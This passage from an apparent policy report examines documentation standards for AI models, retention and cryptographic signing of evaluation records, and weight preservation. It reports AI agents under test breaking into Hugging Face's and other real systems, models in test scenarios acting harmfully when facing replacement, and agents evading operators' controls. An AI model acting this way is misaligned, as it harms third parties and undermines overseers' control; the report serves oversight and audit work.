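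Amironesei and Dunietz add rules about where information goes. If a document includes a field, the field's contents must match its description, and any information that matches the description must appear in that field or be referenced there. A developer that publishes test results therefore can't put them only under "governance", where few people would look. These rules make documents easier to compare, but they don't require anyone to publish a result.

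A profile is a document that adapts a template to a particular setting. Anyone may write one. A profile can make the template stricter by adding fields or making optional fields required, but it can't relax the template. For example, a government buyer could write a profile for frontier models that requires test results and a statement of how long the developer keeps the test transcripts.

The annex contains a default profile for each template. The model profile always requires a short description of the model and a version identifier for the document. It also requires the licence terms if outsiders use the model under a licence. It raises design, training and evaluation from optional to recommended.

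The default profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models. It requires the results of quality checks on any dataset with an intended task. It also requires a risk analysis if someone has publicly documented harm and traced it to this dataset or a similar one, while the model profile only recommends an analysis in that situation. It is hard to see why a frontier developer should have to say less about a model's risks than a dataset's. A developer that documents a model's training data is also meant to use the dataset profile, but may relax the requirements where it lacks the information or can't reveal it.

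Anyone who attests that a document conforms must specify whether it conforms to the basic template or to a named profile. The attestation is valid even if every recommended field is empty. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that a conformity assessment scheme could make the recommended fields compulsory, so a certifier or a large customer could ask for more than the standard requires. A buyer who is told that a model's documentation conforms should ask which profile it conforms to.

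### The model template, filled in

Our developer might fill in part of the default model profile as follows. The values are invented, except for those already used in the example.

| Field | Sample entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Description | General-purpose model that reads text and images and writes text | Required |
| Model version | Sample-4, build 2026-08-14 | Recommended if outsiders can use the model |
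| Cryptographic signature | A digital signature of the stored model | Optional |
| Document version | 1.0 | Required |
| Licence | Link to the terms of use | Required, since customers use the model under these terms |
| Training data | Web pages, licensed text and synthetic text; exact sources confidential | Recommended |
| Evaluation method | 100 intrusion tasks, one attempt each; a second model graded the answers | Recommended |
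| Results | 38 tasks solved | Recommended |
| Reliability of results | 95% confidence interval of 28.5 to 47.5 per cent | Optional |
| Third-party evaluation | None | Optional |
| Risk analysis | Below the danger threshold of 50; better prompts might raise the score | Recommended if someone has publicly traced harm to this model or a similar one |
| Review process | A safety committee approved the release on 28 August 2026 | Optional |
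| Decommissioning date | 31 December 2027 | Required once the developer has planned a date |

The developer could publish only the required rows, with enough detail to identify the model, and truthfully attest to conformity with the default profile without revealing to outsiders that it had run an intrusion test.

If the developer filled in every row, our auditor would learn a lot, including that a model had graded the answers and that no outsider had repeated the test. The entries wouldn't show whether the developer chose the threshold before seeing the score. They also wouldn't include the answers, or the prompts the developer tried and discarded. The template permits extra fields, so the developer could add these, but it probably wouldn't want to publish them.

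The evaluation fields are an awkward fit for an intrusion test because most of them cover how well the model performs its intended use, which presumably does not include breaking into computers. The developer can report the result in the main field, which allows evidence about risks, but the profile has no field for a danger threshold or for how hard the developer tried to get a high score.

### Good documents and old documents

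Amironesei and Dunietz also describe eight qualities that public documents should have. Documents should be correct, based on evidence, easy to understand, and detailed enough for their readers, while leaving out irrelevant or confidential information. They should follow common formats, with versions for people and for software, and readers should be able to find them without many steps or approvals. They should also be maintainable, so that staff can update one part without rewriting the rest.

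The remaining quality, freshness, is more useful to a customer, who wants a document that matches the latest version of the model, than to our auditor, who wants the one that was public on the day of the release. The draft says that organisations "should consider whether and how to store" earlier versions of the document and make them available, so a developer could follow this advice and still delete them all. Under the default profile, our auditor might find out that she was reading version 7 and have no way to get version 1. Signatories of the EU's code of practice, by contrast, promise to keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years.

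The draft names four trade-offs:

- More information helps legitimate readers but can expose secrets or help attackers. The prompts that brought out a model's best intrusion performance are a good example.
- Longer documents are harder to understand, and they cost more to write and maintain.
- Longer documents also go out of date more easily.
- Writing throughout a model's development gives better documents but takes more of everyone's time.

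The advice is to decide each of these according to the organisation's context and objectives. That is reasonable for public documents, since a developer can show an auditor in private what it shouldn't put on a website. But it also lets a developer with little interest in openness justify a very short document.

Some of the most useful advice for our auditor is about internal documents. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that organisations consider writing partial internal documents at milestones, which others can later combine into the public one. They also want subject experts to write accounts of their own work as they do it, with a "documentarian" to coordinate them. If the developer had recorded the threshold of 50 in such a document the week before its final test, the auditor would have the date she needs. However, Amironesei and Dunietz only recommend these practices, and they don't specify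 how long to keep the internal documents.

### Public documents, and models without their systems

The draft covers only documents that the organisation intends to publish. Amironesei and Dunietz expect internal documentation to be more thorough, and they caution that their recommendations may not suit documents for regulators or business partners. Much of what an auditor needs is in these unpublished documents. A standard for them would have to address confidentiality, access and retention, which a standard for public documents can mostly avoid.

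The documentation draft covers only datasets and models. It defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes filters that block dangerous answers and software that lets a model use tools. NIST's original topic might have included whole systems, but the agency left them for later because it judged that practice in documenting them was less mature. NIST says it found no principled basis for including some of the surrounding components and excluding others, and it asked reviewers for suggestions.

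This is a serious limit for frontier models. If our developer's model attempted the intrusion tasks as an agent, its score of 38 also depends on its tools and prompts, and different tools might have changed it. Safeguards matter too, because a developer may release a model that exceeds a danger threshold if it believes its filters will stop misuse. Frontier developers have described such safeguards in their system cards since 2023, so in this respect the proposed standard covers less than these companies already disclose voluntarily. NIST reasonably argues that committees shouldn't standardise what nobody yet does consistently, but it could perhaps have added a field for the tools and safeguards present during a test without trying to document the entire system.

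### What commenters wanted, and what NIST changed

NIST's September 2025 outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, recommended filling in every main field but required none. NIST asked reviewers which fields should be mandatory and how strongly to word the rest.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which represents American businesses, wanted less prescriptive language. It liked the flexible model template and the discussion of trade-offs, and encouraged NIST to build on model cards and ISO/IEC 42001. It also wanted NIST to leave out algorithm types, the number of parameters and the hyperparameters (the settings that control training). It argued that documenting training data in detail could breach licences and expose companies to lawsuits. BSA (2025), a software industry group, also asked for more protection of proprietary information, and for different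 tiers of transparency.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, mostly took the opposite view. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argued that many of the largest risks come from how the parts of a system interact, so NIST should at least commit to addressing system documentation in future work. It wanted advice on how often to update documents, separate treatment of data for pretraining, fine-tuning and evaluation, and a larger role for governance. It also wanted developers to disclose whether their training and test data overlap.

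Both sides could claim some success in the July draft, though the published texts don't prove that any particular comment caused a change. Most of the main fields went from recommended to optional, which is close to what the Chamber wanted. The three technical details it wanted removed remain, but developers may omit them. But NIST also turned the outline's detailed appendices, which were only examples, into profiles that a developer can attest to. A document can now fail to conform, which was impossible when every field was a recommendation.

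The Center for Democracy and Technology got a field added for the stage of training at which the developer used each dataset. Dataset documents also gained a governance field. The draft still doesn't cover whole systems, and a note leaves them for future work. It also still seems to have no field for overlap between training and test data. This matters for our example because if some of the 100 intrusion tasks had been in the training data, the score would partly measure memorization.

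NIST made several other changes that would help an auditor. It added fields to the model profile for third-party evaluation, including what access the evaluators had, and for how the developer retires a model. Perhaps most importantly, the outline advised organisations to omit "legally compromising" information, and NIST changed this to "legally impermissible" information in the July draft. A test result that might help someone sue the developer is compromising, but publishing it is usually lawful. Under the outline's wording, a cautious lawyer could have cited the standard as a reason to leave the result out.

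The Chamber objected that the outline put too much emphasis on "documentation artifacts", which it considered more relevant to audits than to public reporting. The term can mislead, because in the July draft an artifact is just the record that describes a product or service, such as a PDF or a web page. NIST has asked reviewers whether another word would be clearer.

### After the September deadline

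NIST doesn't seem to have published a revised draft or submitted one to INCITS/AI as of December 2026. Its project page, last updated on 30 July, describes the next revision as "possibly final". Comments that arrived after the deadline may still influence what NIST contributes to later committee work.

Even if INCITS/AI proposed the project as early as January 2027, the default ballots and comment periods alone would last until about October, and SC 42 would need more time to answer comments and redraft. Its members could make evaluation results mandatory or remove the few requirements that exist.

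It is too early to tell whether the project saves time. NIST took 16 months to get from the announcement to a first public draft, and ISO/IEC then allow a committee 36 months to reach the approval stage. The project will have been worthwhile if SC 42 accepts most of the text and skips a year or two of early drafting, but if members renegotiate every field, the zero draft will mainly have added a stage. The case for the project is stronger on participation, because a small organisation can send an email much more easily than it can send an expert to committee meetings for three years.

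### The draft on testing and evaluation

The other zero draft covers testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST (2025) asked for comments on an outline by 12 September 2025. On 30 July 2026 the project page still linked only to an outline.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) deliberately avoids prescribing test methods, because these are changing too fast. It proposes a general framework and some definitions, and the definitions have consequences for record-keeping:

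- **Evaluation** means determining how far something meets a set of criteria. The criteria and the method both have to be documented.
- **Testing** is one way to evaluate. It measures specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure.
- **Verification** is an evaluation against specifications, such as those a client has given a supplier.
- **Validation** is an evaluation of whether a product meets the needs of a particular use, so the evaluator has to know what that use is.

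In our example, running the model on the 100 tasks is a test, and concluding that the model is below the danger threshold is an evaluation. If the developer had not written down the threshold, its conclusion would not count as an evaluation under NIST's definition. Validation is harder to apply, because a general-purpose model has no single use to validate it for.

A definition doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so much depends on whether the full draft turns "documented" into a requirement.

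According to the outline, many evaluation results for AI systems show tendencies, not certainties, and go out of date as the system or its surroundings change. Some objectives are also too vague to test with high assurance. NIST therefore considers it especially important to explain these limits when one organisation passes results to another. A frontier developer that follows this advice would publish its score with a date, a margin of error and a description of what the test didn't cover.

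### What CAISSI asks evaluators to record

CAISSI, NIST's centre for frontier AI testing, has been writing more specific guidance, all of it voluntary. In January 2026, when the centre was called CAISI, it published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models, and invited comments until 31 March. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft*, evaluators should document what they intend to measure and how they will use the results. Our developer might have written that the test measured a model's ability to break into computer systems and that a score of 50 would stop the release. If that note had a reliable date, the developer could not later claim that the test had been only an experiment.

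NIST followed in February with AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark tests. It separates two quantities that are often confused in reports (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

The difference can be large. Suppose our model always solves 30 of the 100 tasks, never solves 54, and solves each of the other 16 half the time. Its expected score is 30 + 16 × 0.5 = 38. If the developer reran the same 100 tasks, only the results on those 16 would vary, so the standard error would be √(16 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 2 tasks, and about 95 per cent of scores would be between 34 and 42 per cent. The interval of 28.5 to 47.5 per cent is much wider because it treats the 100 tasks as a random sample of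 all similar tasks. The developer can use the narrow interval to describe the model's performance on its own test, but needs the wide one to make claims about how dangerous the model is.

An evaluator who reports a margin of error should therefore state which quantity it refers to. To calculate the narrow interval, the evaluator needs several attempts at each task and a record of every outcome. NIST also recommends generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can estimate uncertainty more precisely and show how tasks differ, provided the analyst specifies them correctly. These models also need results for individual tasks, so a later analyst could not use either method if the developer had kept only the average.

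The centre's newest draft on testing, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on 24 November as NIST SP 2400-801. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The centre's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

Uplift is the extra ability a model gives its users. In a typical study, two groups attempt the same task, only one of them with the model, and researchers compare their results. This comparison is often more relevant than a benchmark score, because a model that can't break into a system alone might still help a novice do it.

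Uplift studies also make record-keeping more important. An auditor with the weights and the test set can rerun a benchmark three years later, but nobody can repeat a human study with the same participants knowing only what they knew the first time, so the original records are the only evidence of that study. They would have to show how researchers recruited participants and assigned them to groups, how skilled the participants were, which model and tools each group had, and how each person performed. Suppose 12 of 50 novices succeeded with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The difference is 14 percentage points, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 28.5, so two or three misclassified participants could change the conclusion.

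Participant records are also personal data, and privacy law may limit how long researchers can keep them in identifiable form. A good standard for uplift studies would therefore have to specify what researchers should keep after removing participants' names. CAISSI is accepting comments on its draft until 22 February 2027.

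## 2025 to 2026: preserving model weights and proving that records are unaltered

The AI Act, the EU's code of practice, ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's drafts all allow a developer to delete the weights of a retired model. Once the weights are deleted, nobody can repeat the developer's tests. One frontier developer has promised to keep its weights anyway, and software engineers have built tools that auditors could use to check whether stored files are the originals.

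### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it deploys for "significant internal use moving forward".

Anthropic gives safety as one reason for preserving model weights. In fictional test scenarios, some of its models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes that a less drastic form of retirement will make such behavior less likely. It also mentions users who value a particular model and researchers who want to study old ones. Its most speculative reason is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Anthropic doesn't list checking old safety claims as a reason, but preserved weights would also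 help auditors do that.

The company will also keep a report on each model it retires, including the transcript of an interview with the model about its development and use. The interview wouldn't help our auditor much, because a model has no memory of the tests run on it.

The promise leaves several gaps. A developer may test a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) and then train the model a little further before releasing it. The promise would cover the released model but not necessarily the checkpoint that scored 38. It doesn't mention the code or the test environment. It has no provision for the weights if the company goes bankrupt, and no outsider checks that the files still exist.

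Storing a model is also much cheaper than offering it to the public. Anthropic still retires models because, it says, the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with their number. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still use the model in Anthropic's chat service, and others can request access through the API. Anthropic has not promised this for every model, so an auditor would need its help to run most of the others after retirement.

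In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator thezvi praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. It is unclear whether another developer has matched them since. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that his company would keep GPT-4's weights on a hard drive for historians, but that was a social media post about one model. Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough disk space can store a copy. This protects against a company's collapse better than a promise does, but it doesn't help preserve models whose weights are secret, which include most of the strongest ones.

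### What an auditor needs to run an old model

To repeat the intrusion test, our auditor would need several things besides the weights.

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Configuration file | It gives the shape of the network, such as the number of layers, so that the software knows where each weight belongs |
| Tokenizer | It converts text into the numbers that the model reads. With the wrong one, the model receives gibberish |
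| Inference code | It runs the model and sets details such as how the model can tell where a user's message begins |
| System prompt and sampling settings | The system prompt is the standing instruction before each task. The sampling settings control how much chance enters the answers |
| Tools and test environment | An agent's score depends on the tools it had and on the exact versions of the programs it was attacking |
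| The grading model | If another company supplied the grader and has since retired it, nobody can repeat the grading |
| Hardware and numerical settings | The type and number of chips, the drivers and the precision of the arithmetic all affect the output slightly |

Developers could easily overlook the grader because it isn't part of the model under test, but it caused the three errors in our example.

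Even with everything in the table, the auditor won't be able to reproduce the old transcripts word for word. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Turning off the randomness doesn't guarantee identical output, because computers round their results. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and to 0.6 if it starts with the last two. A large model performs billions of additions for each token, in an order that can depend on the chips, the software and the number of other requests the server is handling. The rounding differences rarely matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

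Two honestly reported scores for the same model can differ by chance. Suppose, as before, that 16 of the 100 tasks are toss-ups for the model and that it always solves or always fails the rest. Each run then has a standard error of 2 tasks, and the difference between two runs has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The second score would be within 5.5 tasks of the first in about 95 per cent of cases, so if the first score was 38, anything from 33 to 43 would be unremarkable. A score of 55 would suggest that the developer had tested a different model, changed the setup or misreported the result.

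### The price of ten years in storage

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹² bytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. In 2025 Amazon's list price in its main American region was $0.023 per gigabyte per month for storage with immediate access, and $0.00099 for its cheapest archive, where a customer may wait half a day or more for a file. Over the 120 months of a ten-year retention period, the cost would be:

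- Immediate access: 2,000 × $0.023 × 120 = $5,520
- Archive: 2,000 × $0.00099 × 120 = about $238

Even if prices rose tenfold, the more expensive option would cost about $55,000, while Brundage and colleagues estimate at least $300,000 for their most basic audit. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete a released model's weights, but a better reason to delete checkpoints. Keeping 1,000 checkpoints of the same size would cost about $240,000 in archival storage or $5.5 million in storage with immediate access, before any volume discount. A preservation rule would have to specify which versions it covers.

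These figures leave out most of the costs. The developer has to check the files from time to time, move them when a storage service closes, pay to retrieve them, and keep old software working. It also needs enough chips to run the model. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would require at least 15 of them.

Securing archived weights could easily cost more than the disks that hold them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that developers could introduce over six to 12 months to protect weights against organised criminals and insiders. A developer that already protects its current models this well could extend some of the controls to old ones fairly cheaply, but each archive could be stolen for as long as it exists.

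### How to show that nobody has changed a file

Suppose the developer kept everything and gives our auditor a copy. She still has to find out whether anyone changed the files during the three years. Cryptography can answer this if the developer took a few steps at the time of the release:

1. The developer runs each file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes one character of a transcript, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash.
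2. It lists the names and hashes of all the files in a manifest. In our example the list would include the weights, the tasks, the transcripts, the grades and the note that sets the threshold.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't produce one.
4. It sends the manifest's hash and the signature to a public log, which records the time. The log's operator can only add entries, and outsiders can detect an attempt to remove or change one. The files themselves stay private.
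5. Three years later the auditor hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. She then checks the signature and looks for the entry in the log. If someone has altered a grade, the hash of that file won't match, and she knows which file to ask about.

The signed manifest becomes an attestation when the signer adds a statement about the files, for example that they are the complete outputs of the final test.

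The last check is quick even in an enormous log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash covers everything. To prove that a log of a billion entries contains a particular one, the operator supplies only about 30 hashes (less than a kilobyte), because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion.

A hash conceals the contents of a long transcript but may not conceal a short note. If the note contained only the threshold, a rival could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The developer should therefore add a long random number to the note before hashing it, and keep that number with the note.

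Digital signatures can also become less trustworthy over time. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing today's most common signature methods after 2035, because quantum computers might eventually be able to forge signatures made with them. Records signed in 2026 and kept for ten years would pass that date. The usual remedy is to have someone timestamp the old signature again with a stronger method while the old one is still trustworthy, but somebody has to remember to do this in time.

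### Formats for signing and describing models

The developer doesn't have to invent any of this. Several groups publish free formats, most of which come from ordinary software.

OpenSSF Model Signing, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation, performs the steps above for a model and any files stored with it. The signer can use its own key or Sigstore, a free service that ties a short-lived key to a verified identity, such as a company email address, and runs a public log. Nvidia has used the format to sign models in its catalogue.

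In-toto covers the steps that produce a piece of software. Each signed statement identifies a file by its hash and makes a particular type of claim about it. One existing type lists the tests that passed and failed. Our developer could use this type to link the hash of the weights to the 38 solved tasks, though the format has no field for the prompts the developer tried and discarded.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how well a company can prove where its software came from. The first level requires a record of the build. At the second, the service that built the software signs the record, and at the third, the service also protects the record from tampering by the service's own users. These levels work well for inference code, which a computer can build in minutes from known source files. A training run is much harder to describe as a single build because it lasts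 for months on thousands of chips, and engineers interrupt it and change its settings.

SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for listing a product's components, and both now have fields for AI models. The SPDX fields cover training, known limitations, metrics, decision thresholds and safety risk assessments. CycloneDX has a model card where a developer can enter a score with its confidence interval.

| Format | Status |
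|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Version 1.0 of the software in April 2025, specification in June 2025 |
| in-toto | The Cloud Native Computing Foundation gave it "graduated" status, its highest, in April 2025 |
| SLSA | Version 1.2 in November 2025 |
| SPDX | AI fields since version 3.0 in April 2024. The ISO/IEC edition, ISO/IEC 5962 of 2021, is based on an older version without them |
| CycloneDX | Model cards since version 1.5 in June 2023, version 1.7 in October 2025. Ecma International publishes it as ECMA-424 |

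All five are voluntary, and none sets a retention period. If SC 42 ever wrote requirements for test evidence, it could cite these five instead of designing its own format.

Many publishers of open models don't sign anything. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), many repositories offer little cryptographic assurance about where a model came from or how someone has modified it. A company may claim in a model card that it trained a model from scratch when it altered somebody else's.

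Cisco's toolkit can help when nobody made a hash in time. It first compares the architectures of two models. If that doesn't settle whether they are related, it looks for patterns in the weights that come from a particular training run and survive later fine-tuning. Our auditor could use it to check whether the stored weights are related to a copy that a customer had kept. But a match wouldn't rule out fine-tuning, which might have raised or lowered the intrusion score, so she would still prefer a hash, which reveals any change.

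Official bodies have started to recommend these methods for data. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the NSA and allied agencies advise organisations to use hashes, digital signatures and lineage tracking for external data. The National Law Review reports that NIST proposes, in a preliminary draft, that organisations verify the origin and integrity of training and input data as rigorously as they verify software and hardware. The same methods would work for test outputs.

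### What a signature can't prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. With an entry in a public log, it also proves that the files existed by a certain time. Neither proves that the contents are correct. The three grades that the grading model got wrong would still have valid hashes in the manifest, and the auditor could confirm that they had not changed since they were signed.

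A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but it doesn't prove when the events in the record happened. Suppose the developer logs its threshold on 14 August and its test results on 20 August. The auditor knows that the threshold existed by the 14th, but the developer could have run the test on the 10th and held back the results until the 20th. The auditor can rule this out only if part of the test depends on information that nobody had before the 14th. For example, the developer could log the threshold, wait for a public random number to be published, and use that number to select the 100 final tasks from the 400. The developer could still have tried all 400 in secret beforehand, but it could not pass off an early run as the final one.

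A bigger problem is that a developer can leave out results. Suppose the model solves 51 tasks on average, which is above the threshold, with the same standard error of 2. A single run will score below 50 about 23 per cent of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one score is below 50 is 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73 per cent. The developer can then sign and log a run that scored below 50 and delete the other four, which makes the claim misleading even though every signature is genuine.

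Numbering test runs helps somewhat. If the test software numbers and logs each run before it starts, an auditor who sees run 5 without runs 1 to 4 can ask for the missing ones. But a developer could run the test on another machine with logging turned off. An auditor who suspected this would need records that somebody else controls, such as a cloud provider's bills for computing time. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues place proof against deliberate deception at their highest assurance level.

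Most developers probably won't try to deceive anyone, so for them signing mainly protects against accidents, such as an engineer overwriting the original grades when regrading old answers, or two versions of a model sharing a name. These mistakes are probably much more common than fraud, and signing can catch them with little effort.

### What archive standards would add

Libraries and space agencies have had to keep digital files readable for decades, and two ISO standards describe how. ISO 14721 defines a reference model for archives, known as OAIS. ISO 16363 lists the requirements auditors use to decide whether an archive is trustworthy. Both came from the space agencies' committee on data systems.

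Under ISO 14721, an archive stores a file together with whatever people will need to understand it. For a model, this means the tokenizer, the code and most of the other items on our auditor's list. The archive also records where the file came from, how it relates to other files, who may see it, and a way to check that it hasn't changed, such as a hash.

The most useful idea in the standard may be the "designated community", the group of people for whom the archive keeps its files. The archive has to decide who they are and what it can expect them to know. A developer that promises to "preserve the weights" has not yet identified this group. A historian might be content with the weights and a description of the model, but an auditor who wants to run a test would also need the archive to keep the grader and the test environment.

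Archives also plan for a time when no one has the machines to read a format. They may convert the file to a newer format or write software that imitates the old machine. Converting a model could change its answers if the new format stores numbers less precisely, and even an exact conversion changes the file's hash. The archive would have to keep the original too, or record the conversion and sign the new file.

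ISO 16363 addresses a gap in Anthropic's promise by requiring an archive to have a succession plan, contingency plans or an escrow arrangement in case it closes or its funding changes substantially. In escrow, a third party holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. Businesses already use escrow for the source code of software they depend on. A frontier developer could put an encrypted copy of its weights in escrow and give the key to a different party, so that neither holder could use the model alone.

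Few archives of any kind hold a certificate under ISO 16363. The US Government Publishing Office obtained one for its public documents service in 2018. No frontier developer seems to have applied either standard to its models. Developers have good reason to hesitate, because the standards assume that an archive exists to give people access, while a developer wants almost nobody to have access to its weights. The requirements on succession, integrity checks and planning for obsolete formats would transfer more easily. SC 42 already exchanges documents with ISO's subcommittee on archives and records, so it could borrow those requirements without much trouble.

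### What the 2026 incidents showed about evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July from its own logs and from agent logs recovered from another system. Hugging Face could compare the two sets of records, so it didn't have to rely on OpenAI's account.

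SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed its records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. A small sample of records is likely to miss events this rare. If each case was a single run and the company had kept only a random 1 per cent of its runs, the chance of finding any of the three would have been 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent.

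The same commentary proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", so that an evaluator who discovers a configuration error three months later could tell a customer which tests it affected. In software, the equivalent record shows which version ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what changed. A signed manifest for each run would record most of this. The evaluator could then find the affected tests in minutes by searching its manifests for the hash of the faulty configuration.

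In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga lists three incidents with long delays: one went undetected for 72 days, the developer took 84 days to notify the victim of another, and a developer took about four months to confirm the third. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in longer retention, but the delays support the case for it. Anyone who deleted logs after 30 days would have had no logs left from any of these incidents. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have been enough, though it would have left only about two months to investigate the slowest one. According to FedScoop's *Shared cyber services turn recent OMB memo into cyber advantage*, American federal agencies must keep their security logs searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year, which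 looks like a more sensible minimum for developers too.

He also advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and to rely on logs that the receiving system wrote. Likewise, our auditor's transcripts are good evidence of what the model wrote, but if the model wrote that it had broken into a server, only the server's log can confirm the break-in.

Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) explains that tampering with a model changes its answers in subtle, statistical ways without leaving a clean log entry. Investigators can hardly tell these changes from normal drift, and the supplier's contract may not cover helping them. Comparing the file's hash with a hash of the original weights would immediately show whether someone had replaced or edited the file. This wouldn't help if an attacker had poisoned the training data, because the damage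 would already be in the weights when the developer first hashed them.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published voluntary guidance for developers who face such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) contains ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision. NIST's CAISI wrote them with the other two agencies. Members of a group in NIST's consortium commented on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

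NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.) A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an outsider tricked the agent into an action, the agencies count the action as instructed and don't treat it as the primary cause of a control incident, though NIST's existing guidance on cyberattacks may still apply.

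Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", covers the weights. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it calls for developers to preserve:

- model weights and intermediate checkpoints
- the environments in which the agents worked
- sandbox and network logs
- rejected actions and tool calls

Developers should preserve model weights and environments to the extent necessary to investigate an incident. The Vanguard USA specifies that the environments include those for training, evaluation and deployment. Developers should also keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs sufficient to reconstruct what an agent did, including its tool calls and reasoning.

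No earlier text in this field calls for as much. A developer might delete checkpoints and rejected tool calls, in particular, within days to save space. A signed manifest in a public log would be one way to make the logs tamper-resistant.

The words "to the extent necessary" let the developer, the party that caused the incident, decide how much evidence an investigation needs. The developer may presumably also delete the evidence once it considers the matter closed, even though an outside investigator who arrives later might want more. The agencies could have set a minimum retention period, such as a year after the final report, but keeping every checkpoint of a large model for a fixed period could become expensive, as the storage figures suggest.

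Another difficulty is that a developer can preserve only what still exists when it discovers an incident. If it deletes checkpoints after 30 days and learns of an incident after 84, it will already have deleted the checkpoints from the time of the incident. To follow Practice 5, developers therefore need a routine retention period longer than the time they usually take to notice a problem.

Practice 5 doesn't cover our auditor's case. A low score on an intrusion test isn't an incident, even if the grader made mistakes, so the practice gives the developer no reason to preserve the weights used in an ordinary release decision. If the model later did something serious without instructions, investigators would probably want the test records to see whether anyone could have predicted it.

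The National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the practice with their retention schedules, their duties to preserve evidence for lawsuits, and privacy rules before an incident happens. Otherwise, an engineer following the normal schedule might delete a log that investigators need, or an investigator might break a privacy rule by keeping everything. The article also notes that the agencies don't discuss legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, and suggests that lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This is sound advice for a company that fears a lawsuit, but it could leave an outside auditor without the most useful account of what went wrong.

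The article also predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, although they are voluntary and the agencies don't offer them as legal guidance. If courts adopt that benchmark, a developer that deleted the weights during an investigation would have to explain why.

### NIST's plans for logs

NIST followed on 2 November with Internal Report 8621, which summarizes a workshop it held in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. Participants recommended better ways to preserve evidence and common formats for documenting incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also noticed that investigators struggle to reproduce an incident when a model answers differently under similar conditions. This makes the original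 logs more important, because a rerun may not show what happened the first time.

MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guidance on responding to cyber incidents, and may split it into two parts, one on attacks and one on misuse and malfunction. NIST is also considering whether to extend SP 800-92, its guidance on managing logs, to events in a model's life cycle. The extended guidance could eventually cover events before release that the European logging standards mostly leave out, such as a change to the test code or someone copying the weights.

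Standards for these records may take a long time to write. NIST published SP 800-92 in September 2006 and released a draft revision only in October 2023. It was still working through the comments in the spring of 2026, according to its *Log Management* page. The revision covers only how an organisation should plan its logging, so the technical details would have to go elsewhere. In the draft, NIST says one purpose of log management is to make sure that organisations store records "for the required period of time", which presupposes that a law, a contract or the organisation itself has set that period.

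## 2025 to December 2026: American laws and pledges call for audits and cite standards

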